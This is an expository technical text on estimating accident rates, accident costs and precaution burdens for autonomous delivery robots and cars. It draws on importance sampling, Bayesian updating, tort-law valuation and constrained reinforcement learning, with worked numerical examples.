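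Death rates are even harder to estimate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one on average over the same distance, and none a third of the time. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six over 271 million miles. Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show how many crashes were fatal. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would show only that the rate was below about half the human one. Data from a single city can be too sparse to compare even the combined category. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

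Counting can also mislead when the two sides record different things. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but about half of the driverless cars were empty. Among cars with somebody inside, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Tow counts don't show which vehicles suffered more damage, because operators also tow a driverless car that merely can't resume driving itself. In 791 crashes only the driverless car needed a tow, and in 159 only the other vehicle did.

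Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and Jang found that this can influence how readers interpret them. Jang had a language model classify the reports. The recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those that way.

A delivery company could learn from these methods, but it could not decide how much care to require by comparing its robots with human couriers. A robot can be safer than a courier on a bicycle and still lack a precaution that would cost less than the harm it prevents.

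### Testing where accidents are likely

The company can learn about accidents faster in a simulator, by running difficult trips more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If the company simulates n trips, the estimated accident rate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ W(x) × C.

C is 1 if a trip ends in an accident and 0 if it doesn't. W(x), the weight of situation x, is how often x occurs in real use divided by how often it occurs in the test.

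For example, one trip in 10,000 might pass a busy crossing at night where an illuminated advertisement makes the signal hard to read. A level 2 robot has an accident on 18 in 10,000 of these trips and on one in 50 million of the others. The crossing then accounts for 1.8 accidents per ten million trips overall, and the other trips account for 0.2.

The company simulates 20,000 trips, half of them at the difficult crossing, and sees about 18 accidents. Each accident has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 18 × 0.0002/20,000, or 1.8 in ten million. The company would need 90 million randomly chosen trips to see 18 accidents.

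The remaining 0.2 is as hard to measure as before. The 10,000 ordinary trips will almost certainly produce no accident. If one does happen, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 1,000 in ten million. The estimate is correct on average only because a rare, enormous overestimate offsets the usual small underestimate.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimate varies least if the tester samples each situation in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. For the robot, only about 3% of test trips should be at the difficult crossing, because most of the uncertainty is about the ordinary crossings.

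This requires some idea of where the robot fails, which is hard to get when it hardly ever does. Uesato and colleagues solved the problem by using earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often during training. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Record the starting situation and the outcome of each training run, along with how far training had progressed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given start.
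3. Generate many starting situations at random and use the network to pick out the most dangerous ones.
4. Run the finished agent from those.

The tester finds a failure by trying the most dangerous starting conditions until the agent fails. Estimating the failure rate involves sampling dangerous starting conditions more often, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. The experiments used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over.

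| Median or typical number of runs needed | Car | Human body |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

Training the simulated body took about 300,000 runs, and measuring its fall rate with random tests would have taken even longer. Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the body, 36 never fell in random tests, so those tests could not rank these 36. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

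Finding failures is much easier than measuring their rate, because a search needs to find only one failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weaker ones. A delivery company could use simulated level 0 robots as the weaker agents, but the long waits at level 3 might prevent most collisions at crossings, leaving mostly brake failures. Repeating the starts that caused failures in training takes less work and often finds failures. For one of the simulated bodies it found none, although the agent still fell from other starts.

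Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of three is too coarse for the delivery robot. If the true rate is two in ten million, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6 in ten million, a range that includes the rates of levels 1, 2 and 3.

The designers also have to include the dangerous situations in the simulator. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, study events that people wrongly believe to be impossible and whose consequences they underestimate. They prove that a policy based on such beliefs can fall short of the best one even without estimation error. If nobody at the company thinks that a robot could roll onto a railway line, the simulator will leave that situation out, and reweighting the situations it does contain will not reveal the danger.

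### Extrapolating from near misses

Robots have many more near misses than accidents, and the company can use the pattern of near misses to estimate how often a robot will hit somebody. For example, a robot that records its smallest distance from a pedestrian on each trip might come within 50 centimeters on one trip in 100, 40 on one in 1,000 and 30 on one in 10,000. Coming ten centimeters closer is ten times rarer, so if the pattern continues, the robot will hit somebody on one trip in ten million.

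That estimate needs only tens of thousands of trips, but it depends heavily on the slope. If each further ten centimeters made the event only eight times rarer, contact would happen on about two trips in ten million. An error that small in the slope makes the difference between level 3 and level 2. The pattern may also not hold near zero distance. A robot that sees a pedestrian and passes too close makes a different mistake from one that never sees the pedestrian, and the second kind of accident might not produce any near misses.

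*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models that will answer far more queries than their developers can test. The researchers consider each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query leads the model to behave in a particular harmful way. They use extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries. For instance, if the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000, continuing the trend gives one in 100 among a million.

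The forecasts assume that later queries will resemble the test queries, so the paper suggests drawing the test set from past use or a small trial release. It leaves margins of error, and checks of how well each fitted curve describes the extremes, to future work. Developers can also search for harmful queries directly, but they may find one so unusual that no user would ever send it, or look in the wrong place and miss a common one. Forecasting and searching fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for using both.

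### Revising the estimate after an accident

However the company arrives at its first estimate, it should change it as trips and accidents accumulate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a *gamma distribution*, which works like an imaginary record of a accidents in b trips. After k real accidents in n real trips, the new estimate is

(a + k) / (b + n).

If the company starts from one accident in 5 million trips, it estimates the rate at two in ten million, which is level 2's rate. But it is 95% sure only that the rate lies between 0.05 and 7.4 in ten million.

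The table shows what it should conclude after another million trips at level 2, assuming the rates at all levels change in the same proportion. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs $0.60.

| Accidents in the next million trips | New estimate per ten million trips | Harm prevented by moving to level 3 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | $0.17 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | $0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | $0.50 | 2 |
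| 3 | 6.7 | $0.67 | 3 |

One accident raises the estimate by two thirds, but the company would need three accidents to justify moving to level 3. Its uncertainty about the rate doesn't change this, because a company that decides by averages needs only the average of the rates it considers possible. A company that plans for the worst plausible rate would move sooner.

Good luck can mislead the company more easily than bad luck. After about 1.7 million trips without an accident, the estimated accident rate falls below 1.5 in ten million, and level 1 becomes the better choice under the marginal test. But a robot with exactly level 2's accident rate has a better than 70% chance of completing that many trips without an accident. The company would probably relax its care soon after launch without having learned much.

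The solution is to start from a larger record, if the evidence supports one. If simulator tests and older models had justified a starting record of ten accidents in 50 million trips, a single accident would raise the estimate only to 2.2 in ten million. The company would then need 21 accidents in a million trips to justify level 3, or about 17 million trips without an accident to justify level 1. It should write down its starting record before launch, because after an accident it will be tempted to choose one that justifies what it already wants to do.

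The formula also doesn't account for the cause of an accident. If a robot misreads a signal and level 3 would not have helped, the accident is a reason to fix the signal recognition or avoid the junction, as Starship did in Tallinn, rather than to make every robot wait longer. Once the company has fixed the fault, the old accident is weaker evidence about future ones. Clean trips also become weaker evidence as the software changes, so a company that updates its software every month can't treat 15 million trips spread over several years as a test of the latest version.

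### Does a single trip have a definite risk?

All these methods estimate an average over many trips. Applying a rule about individual choices, such as whether a robot should wait at a particular curb, seems to require a number for the risk on that one trip. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that there is often no such number.

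Burri's example is the owner of Faustus, a pit bull, who wants to know how much danger a walk poses to other people. National statistics suggest 1.37 accidents per million hours of dog-walking. Faustus belongs to a supposedly dangerous breed and lives in a crowded city, but he is good-natured and nearly always on a leash, and his owner is experienced. The owner could guess at the effects, multiplying by ten for the breed and two for the city, then dividing by five, two and two for the three mitigating factors. These guesses cancel out, leaving the national average. But good evidence might show that the breed raises the risk a thousandfold.

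Burri takes the probability of an accident to be the degree of belief that a conscientious person with a good grasp of statistics would have on the available evidence. Such a person would know that a dog's breed and leash affect the risk of a walk but have no data on how much, and so would decline to give a number. Burri assumes that an expert could list the relevant factors, but nobody has measured their effects. This is a different problem from the better-known one of deciding which walks count as comparable. If moral rules depended on the missing number, there would often be no answer to whether someone may walk a dog, which Burri finds implausible. Where law and custom already regulate an activity sensibly, Burri would rely more on those rules and treat the statistics only as averages.

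The objection is weaker when the company chooses one level for the whole fleet, because that choice depends only on averages. It applies more directly to the curb. A company can measure more than a dog owner, since its robots share software and it can simulate one crossing thousands of times, but it still can't measure every combination of rain, crowds, lighting and roadworks.

But the company often doesn't need a precise number. If waiting ten seconds costs three cents, it is worth doing whenever it lowers the chance of a $2 million accident by more than 1.5 in 100 million. The reduction may clearly be larger than that outside a school in the afternoon and clearly smaller on an empty path. Burri allows for this kind of judgment in the example of Lisa, who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. She can be confident that her risk is below the national average because every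 factor is in her favor. When the answer is less clear, a simple convention such as always waiting near schools may be as good as any calculation.

### What an accident costs

The company also needs to know how bad an accident is. The marginal test puts the delivery robot at level 0 if the average accident costs less than about $833,000, at level 1 up to $1.5 million, at level 2 up to $6 million and at level 3 above that.

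Medical bills and lost wages are fairly easy to add up. Economists often value deaths by the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $500 a year for an additional one in 10,000 chance of dying, they receive $5 million for one expected death. Johnson (2009) reports a value of about that size in *The Black Hole Case*, an article about lawsuits against a particle collider. Consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, which would bring the value to around $7.5 million. The robot's $2 million would then be about right if a quarter of its accidents killed somebody and the rest cost about $170,000 each.

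Court awards are a poor measure of how bad a fatal accident is. According to Johnson, American tort law generally gives a dead person's estate nothing for the death itself. The family may recover its own losses, and the estate may recover for suffering before death, but someone who instantly kills a person without family may owe nothing. A company that based its estimate on past damages would therefore take too little care.

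Richard Posner argued for placing a much lower value on a life when the risk is tiny, because people demand less money for each unit of risk as the probability falls. He used $50,000 per life for a very unlikely catastrophe. At that value, no precaution would be worthwhile for the delivery robot, because even the first step would prevent only three cents of harm per trip. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad no matter how unlikely it was, and that the lower demands show only that people reason badly about small risks. This reply is especially strong for a large fleet, which can expect several accidents a year.

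Averages are also hard to estimate when a few accidents account for most of the cost. Suppose that out of 100 accidents, 90 cost $200,000 each, nine cost $6 million each, and one, in which a bus swerves into a crowd, costs $128 million. The average is $2 million. But there is about a 90% chance that a company that has had ten accidents has not had one of the largest kind. Without it, the average is about $730,000, and the company would conclude that its robots should run at level 0.

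Some losses follow a *power law*, under which the chance of a loss greater than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss. The average is then

αm / (α − 1)

if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With a smallest loss of $100,000, the average is $600,000 when α is 1.2 and $2.1 million when α is 1.05. The first value leads to level 0 and the second to level 2, and it would take a great many accidents to tell them apart. Real losses have a limit, since a small robot can hurt only so many people. A lighter or slower robot lowers that limit, which makes accidents less costly and their average cost easier to estimate.

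### Learning the loss from careful experts

If nobody can say what an accident costs, the company can infer it from how much care an expert takes. Hanslope and Aitchison did this on their grid, where each unit of care halves the chance of a slip. In a simplified version where every slip leads to a fall, an expert who chooses c units at a cost of k each must think the last unit was worth k and another would not be. The loss from a fall is therefore between k × 2ᶜ and k × 2ᶜ⁺¹. If each unit costs $1 and the expert chooses ten, the loss is between $1,024 and $2,048.

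Without this clue, it is hard to tell from an expert's behavior how bad the fall is, because someone who wants to avoid the cliff will walk around it whether falling is unpleasant or fatal. Hanslope and Aitchison first tried a standard method that ignores carefulness. Using 10,000 runs, it identified the cliff as bad but greatly underestimated how bad. Their own method estimated the severity much more accurately, using 100 runs by a computer expert that followed the best policy.

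Hanslope and Aitchison then tested a human player on the same four-by-six grid. The player held an arrow key down for longer to move more carefully, and each move reduced a score that started at 200. Human players make mistakes, so the researchers used a second method that doesn't assume perfect play. The inferred rewards varied considerably but still showed that the fall was severe. This evidence is encouraging but very limited, because there were only ten runs and the player was one of the two researchers, who knew the game and its best policy.

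For the delivery robot, if an experienced operator knew the accident rates and chose level 2, the company could infer that the operator valued avoiding an accident at between $1.5 million and $6 million. An operator who believed accidents were ten times as common as they are would take more care, and the company would infer a loss ten times too high. From behavior, the company can infer only the combined effect of the probability, the loss and any extra weight the expert gives to bad outcomes. The grid avoids this problem because the chance of a slip is a known rule of the game. On a sidewalk, the expert may be no better than the company at judging events that happen once in millions of trips.

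### Enormous losses with unknown probabilities

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached full power, a few people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some of them sued to stop it, but no court ruled on the substance of their claims. Johnson considers what would have happened if a judge had applied the Hand formula.

Physicists had concluded that there was no significant risk, which could justify an estimate of either zero or infinite expected harm. Johnson writes that the expected harm is zero if "no significant risk" means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion and the loss of the Earth counts as infinite.

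A finite loss doesn't help much. Posner had made such a calculation for an older collider on Long Island, assuming a one in ten million chance of catastrophe each year for ten years and costs of $1.7 billion. Johnson changed the other figures, all of which were largely guesses:

| Assumptions | Scientific benefit | Loss if the Earth is destroyed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $2.1 billion | $500 trillion | −$100 million |
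| Johnson's variation | $3.0 billion | $180 trillion | +$1.1 billion |
| Posner's benefit, with $5 million per life | $2.1 billion | $30 quadrillion | −$29.6 billion |

Counting future generations until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable would raise the loss to $3.87 septillion. The probability matters just as much. Posner's result would become positive if the yearly chance were one in 13 million instead of one in ten million, and no experiment could distinguish between these two probabilities.

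Johnson concludes that the formula is of little use here and proposes that courts examine how the experts reached their opinion. A judge can ask whether the theory might be wrong, whether the scientists might have made mistakes or neglected warnings, and whether their careers depend on the answer. This is sensible because a calculated risk of one in a trillion means little if the calculation has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

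A delivery company can face a smaller version of the problem. An attacker might take control of its whole fleet and cause $1 billion of harm, and there is no record from which to estimate the chance. The company can instead calculate how likely the attack would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If protection costs ten cents a trip over 100 million trips a year, or $10 million, and removes the danger completely, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 1%. Security experts who can't estimate the probability may still be able to say whether it is well above or well below 1%. If they can't, Johnson's questions about the experts apply to the company's own staff, especially if their bonuses depend on the number of deliveries.

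## Estimating the cost of precautions from learned payoffs

The marginal test also needs a figure for the burden, and on this side the company has plenty of data, because a robot pays for care on every trip. Suppose that tips, refunds and distances make payoffs vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of $5. If the company runs 20,000 trips at each of two levels, the difference between the two average payoffs has a typical error, or *standard error*, of

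√(5²/20,000 + 5²/20,000) = $0.05.

The three increases in care cost 50, 30 and 60 cents, so 40,000 trips are enough to detect any of these costs. Detecting the difference in accident rates between levels 2 and 3 would take around 160 million trips.

The closest decision is whether to move from level 1 to level 2, which costs 30 cents and prevents 40 cents of harm. With a standard error of five cents, there is about a 2% chance that the estimated cost is above 40 cents. The company can reduce the error by simulating the same trips at both levels, with the same weather, distance and customer in each pair. If the two payoffs in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error from 20,000 pairs is about 1.6 cents.

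Finding out what more care would cost also puts nobody at extra risk. Running 20,000 trips at level 3 instead of level 2 costs the company $12,000 and makes accidents less likely. Running them at level 1 saves $6,000 but adds $8,000 of expected harm.

The experiment may be unnecessary with a learning agent, because the agent already estimates the value of its actions. A search found no study that applies the Hand formula to these learned values, but there are several established ways to estimate the burden of a precaution from them.

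### The gap between two actions

The simplest estimate of the burden in a situation s is the gap

Q(s, fast) − Q(s, careful).

If "go now" is worth $9.50 to a robot at a curb and "wait ten seconds" is worth $9.47, waiting costs three cents. This cost can vary by situation, so it suits a rule about individual choices. For example, waiting costs more at lunchtime, when orders are queuing, than at night.

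*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) includes a task in which this gap is easy to calculate. The agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for the correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It can instead take an action that amounts to asking for help, which always earns 0.25. The effect of asking depends on how likely the agent is to label the digit correctly. Asking lowers its expected reward by 0.70 if that chance is 95%, but raises it by 0.15 if the chance is only 10%.

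Each digit is a separate problem, so the gap captures the whole effect of the choice. On a street, what a robot does at one curb affects what it finds at the next. An action value covers only one departure from the usual policy, so the three cents is the cost of a single wait by a robot that otherwise hurries. It is not the cost of a care level, which changes what the robot does at every crossing.

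### The difference between two policies

The *performance-difference formula* connects action values to the cost of a whole policy. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites work by Howard from 1960. The formula uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the policy earns on average from the same situation:

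A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For an old policy and a new one, and without discounting,

return of new − return of old = expected sum of A_old(s, a) over a trip made with the new policy.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted version by following the new policy step by step. On average, each advantage equals the immediate reward, plus the old policy's value for the next situation, minus its value for the current one. Adding up the steps cancels the values in the middle and leaves the new policy's total reward minus the old policy's value at the start.

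This formula applies the old policy's values to the situations the new policy encounters. Suppose a robot has to pass two crossings. If it waits at the first, it reaches the second just before the signal changes, and if it waits there too, it misses the light.

| First crossing | Second crossing | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | $9.00 |
| Go | Wait | $8.97 |
| Wait | Go | $8.95 |
| Wait | Wait | $8.80 |

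For a robot that never waits, the gap is five cents at the first crossing and three cents at the second, where it always arrives early. The total is eight cents, but a robot that waits at both crossings earns 20 cents less than one that never waits. The formula gives the right answer because it uses what waiting costs at the second crossing when the robot has already waited at the first, which is 15 cents.

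*Muesli* (2021) writes the true difference as the sum over the old policy's situations plus an extra term, which is 12 cents here. The extra term is small if the two policies behave alike, but it can be large if the new policy often reaches situations the agent has not trained in. The hurried robot, for example, has never reached the second crossing late.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a version that takes the situations from the old policy and the values from the new one. The gaps are then 17 cents and three cents, which also add up to 20. Taking both from the old policy is a mistake. The company therefore needs some experience with robots running at a given care level to estimate what that level costs. Once it has that experience, comparing average payoffs is simpler, and the action values are mainly useful for finding where on the trip the cost arises.

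### Using records of past trips

The company may hope to avoid a trial by using its existing records. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would do from data collected under another. A common method is the importance sampling that testers use for accident rates, applied to the robot's choices instead of its surroundings. Each recorded trip gets a weight, which is the product over all its choices of

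(chance that the new policy makes this choice) / (chance that the old policy made it).

The estimate is the average of weight times payoff. Suppose the old policy decided by coin toss whether to wait at each of ten crossings, and the company wants to know the payoff from waiting at all ten. A trip with ten waits gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and every other trip gets a weight of zero. Only about 98 out of 100,000 trips will have ten waits. Even a simple average of those 98 has a standard error of about 50 cents, more than the cost of the step from level 1 to level 2. If the old policy waited only a tenth of the time, one trip in ten billion would be usable.

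Careful actions are often rare in the records because an agent that finds them less rewarding stops choosing them. The company can avoid this by choosing the care level at random for each trip. Half the trips are then careful from start to finish, and all of them can be used in the estimate.

Random assignment also prevents errors caused by conditions missing from the records. Suppose remote operators slowed the robots down whenever a sidewalk looked crowded, but the records don't mention crowds. The careful trips were then the more difficult ones, and payoff lost because of the crowds will be counted as a cost of care. Weighting can't correct this error because the crowds weren't recorded.

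### Reading a price from constrained training

The company could instead set a limit on accidents and train the agent to earn as much as it can within the limit. Researchers call this problem a *constrained Markov decision process*. If J_R is the policy's expected payoff, J_C its expected number of accidents and d the limit, the task is to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

The usual training method turns the limit into a penalty, with a number λ (lambda) called the *Lagrange multiplier*, and maximizes

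J_R − λ(J_C − d).

The training program raises λ when the policy exceeds the accident limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the policy is within the limit. At the best solution, λ is the extra payoff the agent could earn if the limit were slightly looser. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies this method to a question-answering system with limits on delay and on the amount of text it processes. One of its multipliers measures how much accuracy the system would gain from one more step.

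With a limit on accidents, λ is the *shadow price of safety*, the reward given up at the margin for each expected accident avoided. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a multiplier's units depend on the problem. If the objective is in dollars and the limit in kilowatts, the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. For the delivery robot, λ is in dollars per accident.

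| Step | Added burden per trip | Accidents avoided per ten million trips | Burden per accident avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $0.50 | 6 | $0.83 million |
| 1 to 2 | $0.30 | 2 | $1.5 million |
| 2 to 3 | $0.60 | 1 | $6 million |

If an accident costs $2 million, the company should take the first two steps but not the third, so the robot again ends up at level 2. The company can draw up this table before anyone agrees on what an accident costs.

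The table could also matter in court. Gilbert and colleagues expect better documentation of learning systems to make their risks more foreseeable, so that courts could judge some design decisions negligent. A company that had recorded a price of $0.83 million for the first step would struggle to defend a robot at level 0.

The burden is easy to measure, but the price per accident avoided also depends on the number of accidents avoided, which is still hard to estimate. If the third step avoided three accidents instead of one, its price would be $2 million per accident, and the company would be indifferent to taking it. Training an agent this way is also hard because accidents are rare.

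The multiplier λ is accurate only for small changes in the accident limit, and it jumps at certain limits when care comes in separate levels. If the limit is three accidents in ten million trips, the best plan is to run half the trips at level 1 and half at level 2, and λ is $1.5 million. At a limit of exactly two, tightening the limit costs $6 million per accident avoided, while loosening it saves only $1.5 million per accident allowed, and any λ between these figures is correct. So λ could be $4 million even though avoiding further accidents would cost the company $6 million each.

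Extreme values of λ have to be interpreted differently. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which trains a driving agent with a separate multiplier for each situation, takes zero to mean that the agent is safely within the limit and infinity to mean that it can't meet the limit at all. If the company allowed 20 accidents in ten million trips, λ would be zero because even level 0 meets that limit, which doesn't mean that more care is free. If the company allowed no accidents, λ would keep rising until it reached the ceiling set by the programmer.

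Even between these extremes, the λ in a training program may not be a price. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that while the policy stays fixed, the exact response of the standard multiplier is zero if the policy is within the limit and as high as possible if the policy is over it. Programs usually adjust λ gradually instead, so its value depends on past violations and the size of each adjustment. According to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, this makes training oscillate and overshoot the limit.

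Some programs also rescale the multiplier. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) rescales it so that λ = 1 gives reward and safety equal influence on the policy, whatever their units. On four navigation tasks, the best multipliers for the same safety limit ranged from 0.73 to 4.33. To compare them as estimates of the payoff lost per accident avoided, each must first be multiplied by the ratio of the two influences before rescaling. It is safer to train agents to several different limits, plot payoff against accidents and estimate this loss from the slope of the curve.

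### Measured trade-offs

Spoor and colleagues plotted such curves for eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot has to move around while avoiding certain objects or areas, and in the other four, a simulated body has to run without breaking a speed limit. Each task has a reward and a separate safety cost, which rises with every violation. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and repeated every run ten times.

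The curves had different shapes. On a task called Circle, reducing the safety cost to about 20 sacrificed little payoff, but reducing it further sacrificed much more. On Button, each unit of reduction lowered the payoff by about the same amount. On Hopper, in which a one-legged body hops forward, the first reductions lowered the payoff a lot, the next ones a little and the last ones a lot again. A designer who started from an unconstrained hopper and looked only one step ahead might stop at once and miss the later reductions that sacrifice little payoff.

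Spoor and colleagues also compared three ways of setting the multiplier, at safety limits of 10 and 25. Dividing the difference in reward by the difference in safety cost gives a rough price for each:

| Task | Best fixed multiplier | Gradual adjustment | Adjustment by a feedback controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Button | 1.29 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Push | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

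The estimated loss of reward from safety on Button varies almost eightfold with the training method. Some of this variation is noise, since the results differed a lot between runs, and several methods missed their limits. On Circle, gradual adjustment got slightly less reward under the looser limit, which would make the estimated loss negative.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared agents trained with and without a safety limit. They ran seven safety methods and one unconstrained method on eight tasks, ten times each, and called an agent safe if its safety cost stayed below 25. The table gives average rewards on the easiest version of three tasks, with the safety cost in brackets.

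| Task | No limit | Standard Lagrangian method | Best safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target | 64.5 (228) | 26.6 (18) | 64.3 (24) |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 205.9 (85) | 100.2 (24) | 176.6 (6) |
| Move in a circle inside a boundary | 127.0 (45) | 89.9 (25) | 114.5 (25) |

On the first task, cutting the safety cost by about 90% reduced the reward by either almost nothing or nearly 60%, depending on the method. A company that had tried only the standard method would have greatly overestimated the burden of precaution.

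Tuning mattered just as much. On the first task, limiting the policy to smaller updates raised the reward of three safety methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which is more than the unconstrained agent earned. The unconstrained agent did not get the same tuning and might also have improved, so this result does not show that precautions increase reward. A fair estimate of how much reward precautions sacrifice requires tuning the agents with and without them equally.

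Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results vary between training runs. The margin of error was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. The standard error of five cents leaves out this variation because it applies only to two particular trained policies. That is enough if the company is choosing between those two. To estimate the cost of a care level in general, it must train several policies at each level. If their average payoffs have a standard deviation of 45 cents, ten policies per level give an estimate with a standard error of 20 cents, and reducing that to five cents would take about 160 per level.

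Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the safety limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. The delivery robot's levels follow the same pattern, with each additional accident avoided costing more than the last. But varying the limit doesn't always produce a usable cost curve. On the hardest version of a simulated racing task, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found that tightening the limit only made the agent exceed it by more.

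Better training methods can achieve the same safety with less loss of reward. *SHAPO* (2026) improved the trade-off between reward and safety at every starting multiplier tested. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two methods that substantially reduced safety costs compared with an unconstrained agent while keeping rewards competitive. In simulated city driving, Li and Okhrin's *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reduced conflicts with other road users by 25% to 45% at the same rate of task success, with comfort measures within 5%. Older estimates of the burden of precautions will therefore tend to be too high.

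These experiments are more useful for their method than for estimating the delivery robot's costs. Their rewards are in points, not dollars, and a typical limit on safety cost is 25 per run, whereas the robot has an accident once in millions of trips.

### Counting harm twice

When designers put a penalty for accidents into the reward, the gap between two values includes both the burden of a precaution and the harm it prevents. Suppose the robot's reward includes a penalty of $2 million per accident and the agent has learned its values correctly. A trip is then worth $8.70 at level 1 and $8.80 at level 2. The step to level 2 seems to cost minus 10 cents, which is its burden of 30 cents less the 40 cents of harm it prevents. The company therefore only has to pick the level with the higher value.

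If it goes on to compare the minus ten cents with the 40 cents of harm, it counts the harm twice. With B for the burden and H for the harm prevented, it requires a step whenever

B − H < H, or B < 2H.

Double counting is therefore the same as using a harm multiplier of 2. The robot would stay at level 2, because any multiplier up to 3 gives that level. But if an accident cost $4 million, the third step would cost 60 cents and prevent 40 cents of harm, and a company that counted the harm twice would wrongly require that step.

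In Hanslope and Aitchison's grid, too, the value of each degree of carefulness already includes the risk of a fall, so there is nothing to compare it with.

If the data contain no accidents, the penalty has never applied, and the gap is almost entirely burden. This is the usual case, since 20,000 trips at level 1 have a 99% chance of passing without an accident. The gap may also reflect small savings, such as less time lost to emergency stops, but these rightly count as reductions in the burden. An agent can also learn part of the penalty. If it has learned a fraction f, comparing the gap with expected harm has the same effect as comparing the burden with 1 + f times the expected harm, and the company will rarely know f.

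A single accident would lower the average payoff over 20,000 trips by $100, making a difference of 30 cents impossible to detect. For the step from level 1 to level 2, including the penalty raises the standard error from five cents to about $11.

The company can avoid all this by estimating rewards and safety costs separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn a value estimate for each. The company can get the burden of precautions from the reward estimate and the number of accidents avoided from the safety-cost estimate, then put a price on the accidents afterwards.

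Other designs mix task rewards with penalties for risk in a way that is hard to undo. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a program to predict the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe situation, and subtract a multiple of this chance from the reward at every step. The learned values therefore include a penalty for risk even on runs without an accident. Zhang and Guo set the minimum penalty high enough to make any unsafe run worth less than the worst safe one. That minimum depends on the range of the rewards and not on how bad an accident would be, so the penalty can't be converted into expected harm. Each run also ends at the first accident, so the agent loses all later rewards, which acts as another penalty.

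### Errors in the learned values

An agent's values are estimates, and small errors can add up over a trip. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the performance-difference formula to value estimates that may be wrong, and its version reduces to the usual formula when they are exact. If a robot makes 60 decisions on a trip and its gap is half a cent too high at each, the total is off by 30 cents, as much as the step from level 1 to level 2. Average payoffs from complete trips don't have this problem.

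Agents also tend to overestimate the value of the option that looks best. Suppose a robot has five equally good ways to cross immediately and one way to wait, and each estimate has a typical error of five cents. The highest of the five estimates will be about six cents too high on average. If waiting actually costs three cents, it will seem to cost about nine on average. The company can correct this by choosing the best option with one half of the data and estimating its value with the other half.

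An agent can also undervalue careful actions because it has rarely tried them. An agent whose estimates start at $0 and move a tenth of the way toward each new result values level 0 at $9.95 after 50 trips. After only ten trips at level 2, it values that level at $5.99, although the true value is $9.20. Level 2 then seems to cost almost $4 a trip instead of 80 cents. If the agent therefore avoids level 2, it will never correct the mistake.

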